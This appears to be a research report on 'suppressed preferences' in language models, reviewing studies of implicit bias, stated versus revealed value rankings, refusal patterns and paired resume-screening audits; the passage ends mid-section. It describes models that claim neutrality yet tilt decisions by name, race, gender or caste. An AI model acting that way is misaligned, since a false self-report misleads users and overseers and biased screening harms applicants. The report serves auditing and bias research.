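# Suppressed preferences in language models and their effect on tasks the models do not refuse

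## What a suppressed preference is and when it counts as leaking

A suppressed preference is one that a language model declines to state, or denies having, but that researchers can measure in another way. Suppose a company uses a chatbot to screen job applications. A manager asks it whether an applicant's name should affect a hiring decision, and it says no. The manager then gives it two resumes that are identical except for the name, and it recommends one applicant for interview and rejects the other. One such result may be chance. But if the chatbot keeps rejecting applicants with the same kind of name over hundreds of pairs, its answer did not accurately predict how it would screen them.

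Developers put a good deal of work into that kind of answer, but users seldom ask for it. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week. About 5.75% of the US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. For each such request, there were several hundred conversations in which people followed the news, researched a policy or looked up a candidate. If Claude had a political leaning, most users would encounter it in those conversations.

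### Stated and revealed preferences

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer then shows the model examples of good answers and rewards replies that human raters or other models score highly. This stage shapes how the model answers and also teaches it to refuse, which means declining to do or answer what the user asked.

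In this report, a "preference" is a tendency to choose one option over another that persists when a tester repeats the question, rewords it or swaps the order of the options. This definition leaves open whether models feel or want anything. A model's stated preference is what it says it favours when asked directly, including a claim to favour nothing. Its revealed preference is what its choices show it favours, whatever it says.

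Post-training can change what a model says about its preferences and how it handles other tasks by different amounts. A developer can foresee the question "Which party do you support?" and train a good answer to it. That training may have little effect on how the model cuts a news story to a hundred words, because the request looks nothing like the question. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

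### The three-part test

An indirect task is ordinary work, such as ranking resumes, in which a preference could change the result although nobody asks about it. Leakage is the effect of a suppressed preference on the result of an indirect task. To show leakage, researchers have to establish three things about the same model:

1. Asked directly, the model declines to state a preference or claims to be neutral.
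2. In a task that it does not refuse, the result shifts with a detail that should not matter.
3. The shift has the same direction as a preference that the researchers measured separately in that model.

The second part alone shows bias. That is already serious, since an applicant who loses an interview because of a name is harmed whatever the cause. But a model can tilt toward one group without preferring it. The model may favour whichever resume comes first, and a careless tester may always put the same names first. A name may also hint at an applicant's age or first language, which the model then treats as relevant to the job. A model could even tilt against the group it favours in other settings, for instance if its developer trained it to compensate for a well-known prejudice.

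Not every preference that affects a task is suppressed. A model that recommends a programming language when asked, and then writes its code in that language, has an open preference. The user knows about it and can ask for a different language.

The distinction affects what an auditor should do next. If the tilt comes from one badly built screening prompt, rewriting the prompt may be enough. If it comes from a preference that the model denies, the auditor should expect similar tilts in other work and cannot rely on the model to report them.

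The difficulty with Part 3 is that the model will not state the preference researchers need to measure. They usually infer it by having the model choose between options many times and looking for a pattern.

### Why developers train models to withhold opinions

The large developers have published their reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude, like most professionals who deal with the public, should by default not volunteer political opinions. Anthropic wants Claude to be fair and to be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. Part of the argument concerns scale. A person who nudges acquaintances towards a view reaches only a few people, but Claude talks with so many at once that the same nudges could shift opinion in a whole society or make it more uniform.

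OpenAI gives more weight to the user's control. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it regrouped the guidance for its models under five values, including human agency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI had explained in March that objectivity is a default which only an explicit instruction can override, so that a model's point of view does not drift without anyone noticing. That explanation probably still holds after the October revision, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

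Outside observers have suggested less idealistic motives. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's standing instructions to call for neutral terms and trained it not to imply that one ideology is superior. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* described this as an adjustment to current political demands in the United States. Whatever the motive, an audit has to consider the method, because rewarding neutral answers changes the answers first, and its effect on other work is an open question.

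OpenAI and Anthropic both want a model to discuss topics such as abortion or taxation fully and accurately, without campaigning for a side. OpenAI described a refusal to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda" in an earlier version of the Model Spec, as Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* noted. Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

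### Reticence and false neutrality

Anthropic allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself but not to create a false impression, and it lists "selective emphasis" as one way of doing so. The ban on deception covers essays, code and summaries as well as direct statements. By this standard, professional reticence is honest only if the behaviour is also neutral. For example, a librarian who never tells visitors how she votes is not deceiving them, as long as she helps them all equally well. If she quietly leaves one party's books off the display, her silence misleads visitors, because they take it as a sign that politics does not affect her work.

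Part 1 of the test accepts both replies like "I would rather not give an opinion on that" and replies like "I have no preference." The second kind is more serious because only it makes a claim about the model, which a test of behaviour can prove false. A model that says it has no preference and then shows one in its work has told the user something untrue.

A false claim of neutrality is not necessarily dishonest. Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs, and a model may make the claim without attempting to mislead anyone. Post-training may have taught it to say it is neutral, while the tilt in its work came independently from earlier training text. The user is misinformed either way. Anthropic also asks Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked, and a false claim of neutrality falls short of that aim even if unintended. The introduction to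 the web edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

### From the implicit association test to language models

Psychologists had already found this gap between what people say and what they do. In 1998, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published the implicit association test, in which participants sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. The test measures how quickly they respond (Lin and Li, 2025, *Implicit Bias in LLMs*). People sort faster when two concepts they associate share a key, and many who sincerely endorse equality are still faster when unpleasant words share a key with a marginalized group.

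Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the idea by measuring word choices instead of response times. They used GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, as their motivating example because it passed direct tests of bias. In 98% of cases where a question did not give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly answered that it could not tell. It also wrote about different groups in a similar tone and treated them almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

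In the word task, the model receives two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and writes one of the labels after each word. The score measures how closely the answers follow a stereotype:

score = (stereotyped words given to A ÷ all words given to A) + (stereotyped words given to B ÷ all words given to B) − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means the strongest possible association. In one response GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1. In another it assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and two humanities subjects and five sciences to "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

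In the decision task, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to two roles. For example, GPT-4 described a Black and a White job candidate and recommended which should apply for a job as an executive and which as a secretary. An answer scores 1 if the person from the marginalized group gets the worse role and 0 if the other person does, so an unbiased model would average 0.5.

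Bai and colleagues gave these tasks to eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Claude 3 models and four models built on Meta's LLaMA. All eight are now well out of date, and later sections cover newer ones. The 33,600 prompts covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in the word task and the same number in the decision task. GPT-4 tended to assign the White candidate to the executive post. It overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people, yet when dividing a wedding workshop and a management workshop between a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to give management to Ben. When asked to check its own answers for bias, it mostly found none. Refusals removed only about 20% of the decision tasks.

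The size of the effect is less clear than its existence. With so many prompts, even a small bias is statistically significant, and the decisions were less biased than the word associations. GPT-4 was also less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time, though not perfectly fair. It approved of female students taking science in 91% of cases and humanities in all of them. A screening system that scores each resume alone may therefore be less biased than one that compares candidates side by side.

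The direct tests show that GPT-4 meets part 1 of the criterion for leakage. The researchers did not report those tests for the other seven models, so we don't know whether they meet it. The evidence for part 2 is good but not conclusive, because the model wrote the profiles itself and the two people could differ in more than their group. Resume audits avoid that problem by changing only the name.

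The study was ahead of its time on part 3, because Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt and compared the results. When the word score rose from 0 to 1, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of about 2.7. This suggests a common direction, although the finished word list was still part of the prompt when GPT-4 made its decision and may have influenced it. The word task also may not measure a preference. Linking Julia with weddings is a stereotype about who does what, and it need not involve favouring Ben. The task that sorts pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black" comes closer to measuring a preference. The researchers note that psychologists still dispute how well such associations predict people's behaviour.

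The two sets of 19 stereotypes differed. On average, the models showed no bias about Asian or Hispanic names in the word task, but their decisions disadvantaged people with those names, and GPT-4 steered these applicants towards lower-status jobs. Under the three-part test, this is bias without evidence of leakage. For Buddhism and body weight, the models showed the stereotyped associations in the word task but no significant bias in their decisions.

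## Measuring what the model says and building a matching indirect task

An audit for leakage needs to measure both what a model says about a set of groups when asked and how it treats those groups in ordinary work. Both measurements are easy to get wrong. Discarding refusals can make a model that refuses often look fair, and permitting only A or B as an answer forces a model to pick one even if it has no preference.

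### Asking directly

The auditor starts with a list of groups, companies or causes and asks the model to choose within each pair. Each question needs several wordings, because the model's answer can change with the wording. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) used ten paraphrases of each of its 23 general questions. In ten of the eleven wordings of one question, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should depend on contribution. It disagreed in the other, so an auditor who had used only that wording would have recorded the opposite view.

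The order of the options needs the same care. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer. When two options were equally attractive, six of the models would pick the one in their favoured position at least 76% of the time. Presenting every pair in both orders exposes this bias.

The auditor then runs the set twice, once with only two permitted answers and once with "equal" and "it depends" added. Models also tend to refuse more when the prompt does not require an answer. In a task about offensive language, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, refused 74% of the time when the prompt did not restrict its answer. The wording made little difference when models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Refusal rates are therefore hard to interpret without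 knowing the prompt.

A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option to comparisons between demographic groups. The models then made fewer definite choices, but the choices they did make were heavily skewed. Some models' outputs described their choices as random, but those choices were far from evenly split.

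The auditor should report both how often the model gives a definite answer and how far those answers tilt towards one group. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a single score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about two groups, of which 80 are neutral, 18 favour group A and 2 favour group B. The tilt among the definite answers is 2 × 18/20 − 1 = 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying this by the share of definite answers, 0.2, gives a combined score of 0.16. The tilt is better evidence of a preference, although it rests on only 20 answers, while the combined score is a better guide to how often a user would encounter that preference.

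### Recording refusals as data

Many audits delete refusals before scoring anything, because a reply like "I can't assist with that" gives a bias detector little to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined what this removes. The researchers asked three small open-weight models about matters such as renting a room to, or working with, Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. On a second set of prompts, which asked what action to take, Llama refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

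Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and ran seven bias detectors. None identified the difference in refusals. Several showed a smaller gap between the nationalities than before, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive and so counts as a clean answer. One detector, which searches for hurtful words, showed a larger gap, but only because it split "can't" into two pieces and "can" was on its list. The filter that finds refusals can also distort the result. Before the researchers allowed for curly apostrophes, it missed 20 refusals of North Korean prompts, which made the ratio between the two refusal rates on the second set 1.15 instead of 1.76.

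The remedy is to report each group's refusal rate next to the bias in the answers the model gave. *Position* (2026), a position paper on fairness testing, includes a similar reporting template. It uses the largest difference in refusal rate between any two groups, with an illustrative rule that flags differences above ten percentage points. Kashif and colleagues would also separately count responses that open with a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the speaker is an AI, before answering. In their data these disclaimers were more common for Americans, so merging them with refusals would have hidden part of the pattern.

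A refusal to answer a direct question is evidence for part 1 of the three-part test. Uneven refusals of tasks are unequal treatment but not leakage, which concerns tasks the model carries out. Kashif and colleagues did not measure a separate preference between the nationalities, so their study cannot show leakage. Refusals are not good evidence of fairness, though, because *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) found that when models refused less often, their choices between groups were skewed.

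### Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

Hundreds of pairwise answers are hard to read, so researchers convert them into one score per option. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every option has a strength, and that the difference between two strengths determines how often the model chooses one over the other. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the same idea on a convenient scale:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

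Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 600 points about 97%.

Suppose an auditor asks a model to choose between each pair of three charities 100 times. The model picks A over B 76 times, which puts A about 200 points above B. It picks B over C 64 times, which puts B about 100 points above C. The scores are 300, 100 and 0, which predict that the model will pick A over C about 85 times. If it does, the three scores summarize the 300 answers well. If it usually picks C over A, the choices form a cycle and no ranking can fit them all. Wang and colleagues found that such cycles were less common in more capable models, at least for choices between questions.

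The calculation can also correct for the order in which the options are listed. Suppose the model picks A over B 90 times in 100 when A comes first (odds of 9 to 1), but only 50 times in 100 when A comes second (even odds). Wang and colleagues add a term for position to the Bradley-Terry model, which here gives odds of 3 to 1 for A, or a lead of about 190 points. An auditor who always listed A first would have reported a lead of about 380 points.

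These scores are relative to the other options on the list, so a high score does not show that the model favours an option in absolute terms. A model forced to choose between three charities will produce a ranking even if it would treat all three alike in practice.

### How neutral answers change the comparison

An auditor who has both a model's stated ranking and its revealed one can check whether they agree. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Gap* for 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, they asked the models which of two values should generally take priority, using five wordings and presenting every pair in both orders. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas. In one, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial and must choose between two actions. Each choice counts as a win for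 the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. They computed Elo ratings from these wins and losses.

They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With four values and the top two swapped, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

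When Mahajan and colleagues forced a choice on both sides, the correlation varied widely between models. When they allowed neutral answers on the stated side only, and left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. This is probably because a model with no real preference between privacy and creativity still has to name one when forced, and a few dozen such answers can scramble a ranking of 16 values.

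When the researchers allowed neutral answers on both sides, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This doesn't mean that those models act against their stated values, because some gave so many neutral answers to the dilemmas that little remained to rank. The 8B versions of Mistral 3 were neutral in nearly all of them. The same model can look consistent, inconsistent or impossible to assess depending on which answers researchers permit, so they need to report this when they publish a correlation.

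For an audit, the second arrangement seems best, where the model can be neutral when asked for its view but has to choose when the auditor measures what it favours. It still leaves a gap where suppressed preferences would be. Neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of stated answers, and a model at 100% has no stated ranking to correlate with its revealed one. For that model, the auditor has to compare the claim of neutrality with the revealed ranking and check whether the ranking stays consistent across wordings and orders.

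Many of the 24 models come close to meeting part 1, since they often declined to rank values. The study does not meet part 2, because its dilemmas are open questions about right and wrong, where truthfulness or privacy is a legitimate reason for choosing an action. It does offer a way to make the comparison in part 3.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow the higher-ranked value whenever two conflicted. A few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, became modestly more consistent, but many became less so, and the Claude models consistently got worse. The number of values may be part of the problem. In earlier work that Mahajan and colleagues cite, a similar prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values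 but only about 4% with six.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ran into the same difficulty with medical decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a diagnosis. Together, the two answers imply a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. For example, a model that diagnoses the disease at a probability of 20% is acting as if a missed case were at least four times as bad as a false alarm. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, described their own trade-offs poorly and did not reliably adopt a different one when told to. Their preferences were misstated rather than suppressed, so part 1 fails. But the result suggests that a model's account of its priorities can't replace testing, and that an instruction can't be assumed to fix a tilt.

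### Hypothetical choices

Gu and colleagues also compared how often a model followed a principle in the abstract with how often it did so in specific situations. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For instance, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and had a self-driving car swerve into one pedestrian to spare five, but would not have the car swerve into two.

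Wang and colleagues object that these "revealed" choices were as hypothetical as the stated ones. The model was not driving a car and had no reason to think it was. Nottingham, a co-author of Mahajan's, criticizes prompts that tell the model it is a person, such as "You are Peter", with an income and a choice of two women to date. Some of the pairs also do not match. Agreeing that one death is acceptable to save five lives does not commit anyone to accepting two deaths. Gu and colleagues ask whether people value looks over money in a partner, but a model can believe that people do without sharing the preference.

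Gu and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it stated too few principles, but its results are the most relevant to suppressed preferences. It gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even when told to pick one of two options, yet made definite choices in the specific situations. It meets part 1 better than the other two models, but the study does not show whether those choices followed a preference that would also affect ordinary work.

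Mahajan's dilemmas are hypothetical too. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by making each model carry out the task it chooses. A model that picks the shorter of two lists to alphabetize then has to alphabetize it. The choice therefore has a consequence, although it is debatable whether extra work matters to a model the way losing money matters to a person. The study measures revealed preferences but does not test whether models deny them, so it does not address part 1. The UK AI Security Institute has investigated whether models give worse help on subjects they disfavour.

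An indirect task has the advantage that the auditor sees the model do the work and does not have to guess what it would do. If the model ranks one applicant's proposal above another's, for example, that is the ranking a user would act on.

### Matching the indirect task to the direct question

Suppose the auditor asks a model whether it favours applicants of one nationality over another, and it answers that it does not. A matching task would have the model rank research proposals that are identical except for the applicant's nationality. The task should use the same nationalities as the direct question. Otherwise, a difference between the two results may only reflect a difference between the groups. The prompt should not mention fairness or ask for the model's opinion.

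The task also needs a separate session. Gu and colleagues warn that a model which has just stated a principle may try to stay consistent with it, so they used a new session for every prompt. Answers to a task can also influence a later measurement and inflate the link between the two. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4's word associations were still in its context when it made its decisions.

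Another choice is whether to show the model one person at a time or two together. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested both formats with the same material. For example, one prompt might ask whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and another whether it should hire Mary or James. Models usually treated the groups almost alike when asked about one person at a time, but they showed much stronger preferences when comparing two people directly, and not always in the expected direction. In one set of scenarios where being chosen was an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B picked the woman over the man about 88% of the time, though it showed almost no difference between them when asked about each separately. The difference between the two formats disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the question.

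Comparison is therefore the more sensitive test, and auditors should use it to find a preference. To learn what a particular product does, they should copy that product's format. Marcuzzi and colleagues show the kind of bias described in part 2 in many models, but do not match it to a separately measured preference.

### A worked case with seven tasks

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, set out to test whether the same model shows different amounts of bias when the test is obvious and when it is not. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including race, religion, accent and caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia. Their tasks run from explicit to implicit:

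1. **Decision making:** choose which of two people, described by group, receives a role or an invitation.
2. **Plausibility:** say which of two sentences makes more sense when only the group differs.
3. **Long-form writing:** write a short comparison of two people from different groups.
4. **Sentence completion:** finish a sentence about a member of a group in a positive or negative tone.
5. **Fill-in-the-blank:** pick the group that fits a description such as "pure and sacred".
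6. **Continuation:** choose what happens next from a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant option.
7. **Association test:** invent two people from different groups and assign them to two roles.

The stereotype score is the number of stereotyped answers divided by the number of prompts the model answered. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by all prompts. Reporting the two separately is good practice, but a reader has to combine them to see how often a model produces a stereotype across all prompts.

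Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training redirects bias instead of removing it. They say models resist stereotypes in explicit tests but reproduce them in implicit ones. Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which refused 22.9% of the decision prompts and chose the stereotyped option in every one it answered. In sentence completion, it refused only 1.6% and had a stereotype score of 0.574.

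The explicit task produced more stereotypes than the implicit task, so these figures do not show bias moving to the implicit one. Even if every refusal counts as free of stereotypes, the model gave a stereotyped answer to about 77% of the decision prompts (0.771 × 1.00) and about 56% of the sentence completions (0.984 × 0.574).

The 77% is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues list 2,478 decision prompts, and a refusal rate of 22.9% would leave about 1,900 answers, but they scored only 1,227. If all the missing answers were free of stereotypes, the rate would drop to about 50%, slightly below the rate for sentence completion. That assumption is the most favourable to their conclusion, and the difference is still small.

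The scores for all seven models are just as mixed. The explicit average covers the first two tasks, and the implicit average covers the last four.

| Model | Decisions | Plausibility | Sentence completion | Explicit average | Implicit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.910 | 0.156 | 0.871 | 0.533 | 0.623 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.000 | 0.696 | 0.574 | 0.848 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.998 | 0.464 | 0.922 | 0.731 | 0.604 |
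| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.785 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 1.000 | 0.772 | 0.990 | 0.886 | 0.818 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.000 | 0.565 | 0.961 | 0.783 | 0.831 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.988 | 0.643 | 0.717 |

Four of the seven models scored lower on the implicit tasks than on the explicit ones. The other three scored higher by less than 0.1.

Some of the individual results fit the headline better. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on plausibility and 0.871 on sentence completion, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.285 and 0.988. But the sentence about the marginalized group always came first in the plausibility task, so a model that tends to pick the second sentence would seem to reject stereotypes. Haiku also scored 0.910 on decisions, the most explicit task, and 0.149 on continuation, an implicit one, so its results depend heavily on the task but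 not on how explicit the task is.

The refusals in the fill-in-the-blank task are stronger evidence, because the format stays the same and only the description changes. On average, the seven models refused 13.6% of the race prompts when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was positive. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models answered, they nearly always chose the stereotyped group. Safety training may well block insults more often than compliments that imply the same hierarchy. But the difference was close to zero for social class and accent, and even for caste the models answered more than 90% of the negative prompts.

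The scores are also hard to compare across tasks. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as unbiased on every task. That makes sense for a choice between two people, but a model picking at random from three continuations would score about 0.33, and an ideal sentence completion would contain no stereotype. Some prompts are explicit requests for stereotypes. In the association test, the model has to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions", so a model that follows the instructions may only be describing society. GPT-5.4-mini also judged the sentence completions, including its own, although its verdicts agreed fairly well with human raters'.

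Kumar and colleagues all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells safety testing and security tools for AI systems and stands to gain if buyers conclude that standard tests miss bias. This is a reason to check their figures, and they published enough detail to do so. Under the three-part test, the study provides evidence of bias for part 2 and reports some refusals relevant to part 1. It lacks the separate measure of which groups each model favours that part 3 requires. A model that associates Brahmins, the highest-ranked caste, with purity knows a stereotype but may not favour Brahmins.

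### A closer match between explicit and implicit questions

Vedula and colleagues avoid comparing different tasks by keeping the question the same and changing only how the prompt conveys the group. In the explicit version, the model reads about an old man and a younger man and has to say which one has trouble remembering things. In the implicit version, it reads about Person A, who has wrinkles, and Person B, who has smooth skin. Nothing in either story answers the question, so the correct reply is that the answer is unknown. To make sure the cues work, the researchers asked 110 people which group each cue suggested, and kept 60 of the 140 cues.

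Eight open-weight models answered correctly 87% of the time on average in the explicit version and 27% in the implicit one. The bias score, calculated like the 0.16 in the earlier example, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Caste produced the largest bias, with an average score of 0.60. When a control replaced the cues with irrelevant details such as owning a blue pen, the models answered correctly at least 93% of the time, so the format of the implicit prompts did not cause the errors.

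Like the open-weight models, three closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, gave more definite answers when the group was implicit, but their answers became little or no more stereotyped. The bias score rose from 0.02 to 0.10 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell slightly for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Vedula and colleagues tested these models on only 600 questions, so they could have missed small effects, but they would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in the open-weight models.

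The open-weight models meet parts 1 and 2 of the test. They usually decline to judge between named groups, but they do judge when a cue replaces the name. Part 3 is still missing, because a stereotyped belief is not a preference. An auditor could test it by having the same models choose between the same groups many times, in both orders, and checking whether the resulting ranking predicts which groups fare worse when only a cue is present.

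## Testing resume screening

Resume screening is a good indirect task for an audit because the model gives a clear decision, an applicant's name should not affect the decision, and employers already use screening software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, cite the case as a reason to find out whether language models discriminate in hiring, and in which direction.

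### The paired resume test

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending made-up resumes to employers in Boston and Chicago. Resumes with White-coded names (names that Americans associate with White people) received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-coded names. An employer who receives the same resume under two names may become suspicious, but a model that starts a new session for each resume cannot notice the repetition. Researchers can therefore give the model a paired test, in which the two resumes differ only in the name.

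Gao and colleagues tested resume screening with 14 models and 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each posting they created four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The researchers allowed no explanation in the answer and switched off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

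Most pairs tell the researchers nothing about direction. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. The other 1,396 were discordant pairs, in which it approved one candidate and rejected the other. It approved only the White-coded name in 953 of them and only the Black-coded name in 443. Pairs with matching answers add equally to both groups' approval rates, so they cancel out in the difference:

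gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

Only the discordant pairs show which group the model favoured, but the matching pairs also affect the size of the gap because they are part of the 24,024.

McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. If names had no consistent effect, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 of the 1,396 would go each way. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is:

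χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for using whole numbers. Chance alone would give a value above 10.8 only 0.1% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence of a consistent tilt. The test treats the pairs as independent, but every four share a job posting, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis by resampling whole postings and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

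A small audit could easily miss this bias. With 500 pairs, the same behaviour would produce about 29 discordant pairs, split roughly 20 to 9. The statistic would be about 3.4, so the auditor would report no significant difference.

### Results for fourteen models

In the table below, a positive gap favours White-coded or male names and a negative gap favours Black-coded or female names. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The last column gives the share of race pairs in which the two candidates received different answers, calculated from the counts Gao and colleagues published.

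| Model | Year | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Discordant race pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03* | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | −0.16* | −0.68 | 11.7% |
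| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | −0.40 | not reported | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-coded names and the only one that clearly favoured men. The other 13 either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. The smallest gaps, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok on race and Gemma on gender, are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

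Gao and colleagues describe the pattern as a reversal between model generations. The evidence for the later models is strong, but they tested only one model from the earlier generation. GPT-OSS-120B approved 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, even though the prompt was the same. This difference is unexplained, so the model's results deserve less weight.

How much a two-point gap matters depends on how many people a model approves. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, including about 92% of those with White-coded names and 90% of those with Black-coded names. Claude 3 Haiku approved only 25%, including about 28% of women and 22% of men, a gap of 5.8 points. The four-fifths rule, a common first check for discrimination in the United States, flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of another group's. GPT-3.5-turbo would pass this check on race despite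 its statistic of 186, while Claude 3 Haiku would narrowly fail it on gender, because it approved men at about 79% of the rate for women.

A model with no average gap between groups may still treat individuals arbitrarily. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in more of the race pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences nearly balanced out, with 871 pairs favouring White-coded names and 904 favouring Black-coded ones. Some applicants still lost an interview when only the name had changed. Part of this may be random variation in the model's answers, which an auditor can measure by submitting the same resume twice under the same name. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) found a related problem when one model summarized resumes and another judged the summaries. Changing the name made the outcome less stable without consistently helping one group, which ordinary fairness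 audits may miss.

### Adding company details and selective hiring

The prompts in that audit gave the employer, job title, location and date, but no job description, and they set no limit on how many people the model could approve. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested prompts that more closely resembled a real hiring task.

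The researchers started with real resumes from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder of discrimination law, and another banned favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. The simple prompts added little else, while the realistic ones also named the employer and included text about its culture from its careers page. In some tests, the prompt also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%.

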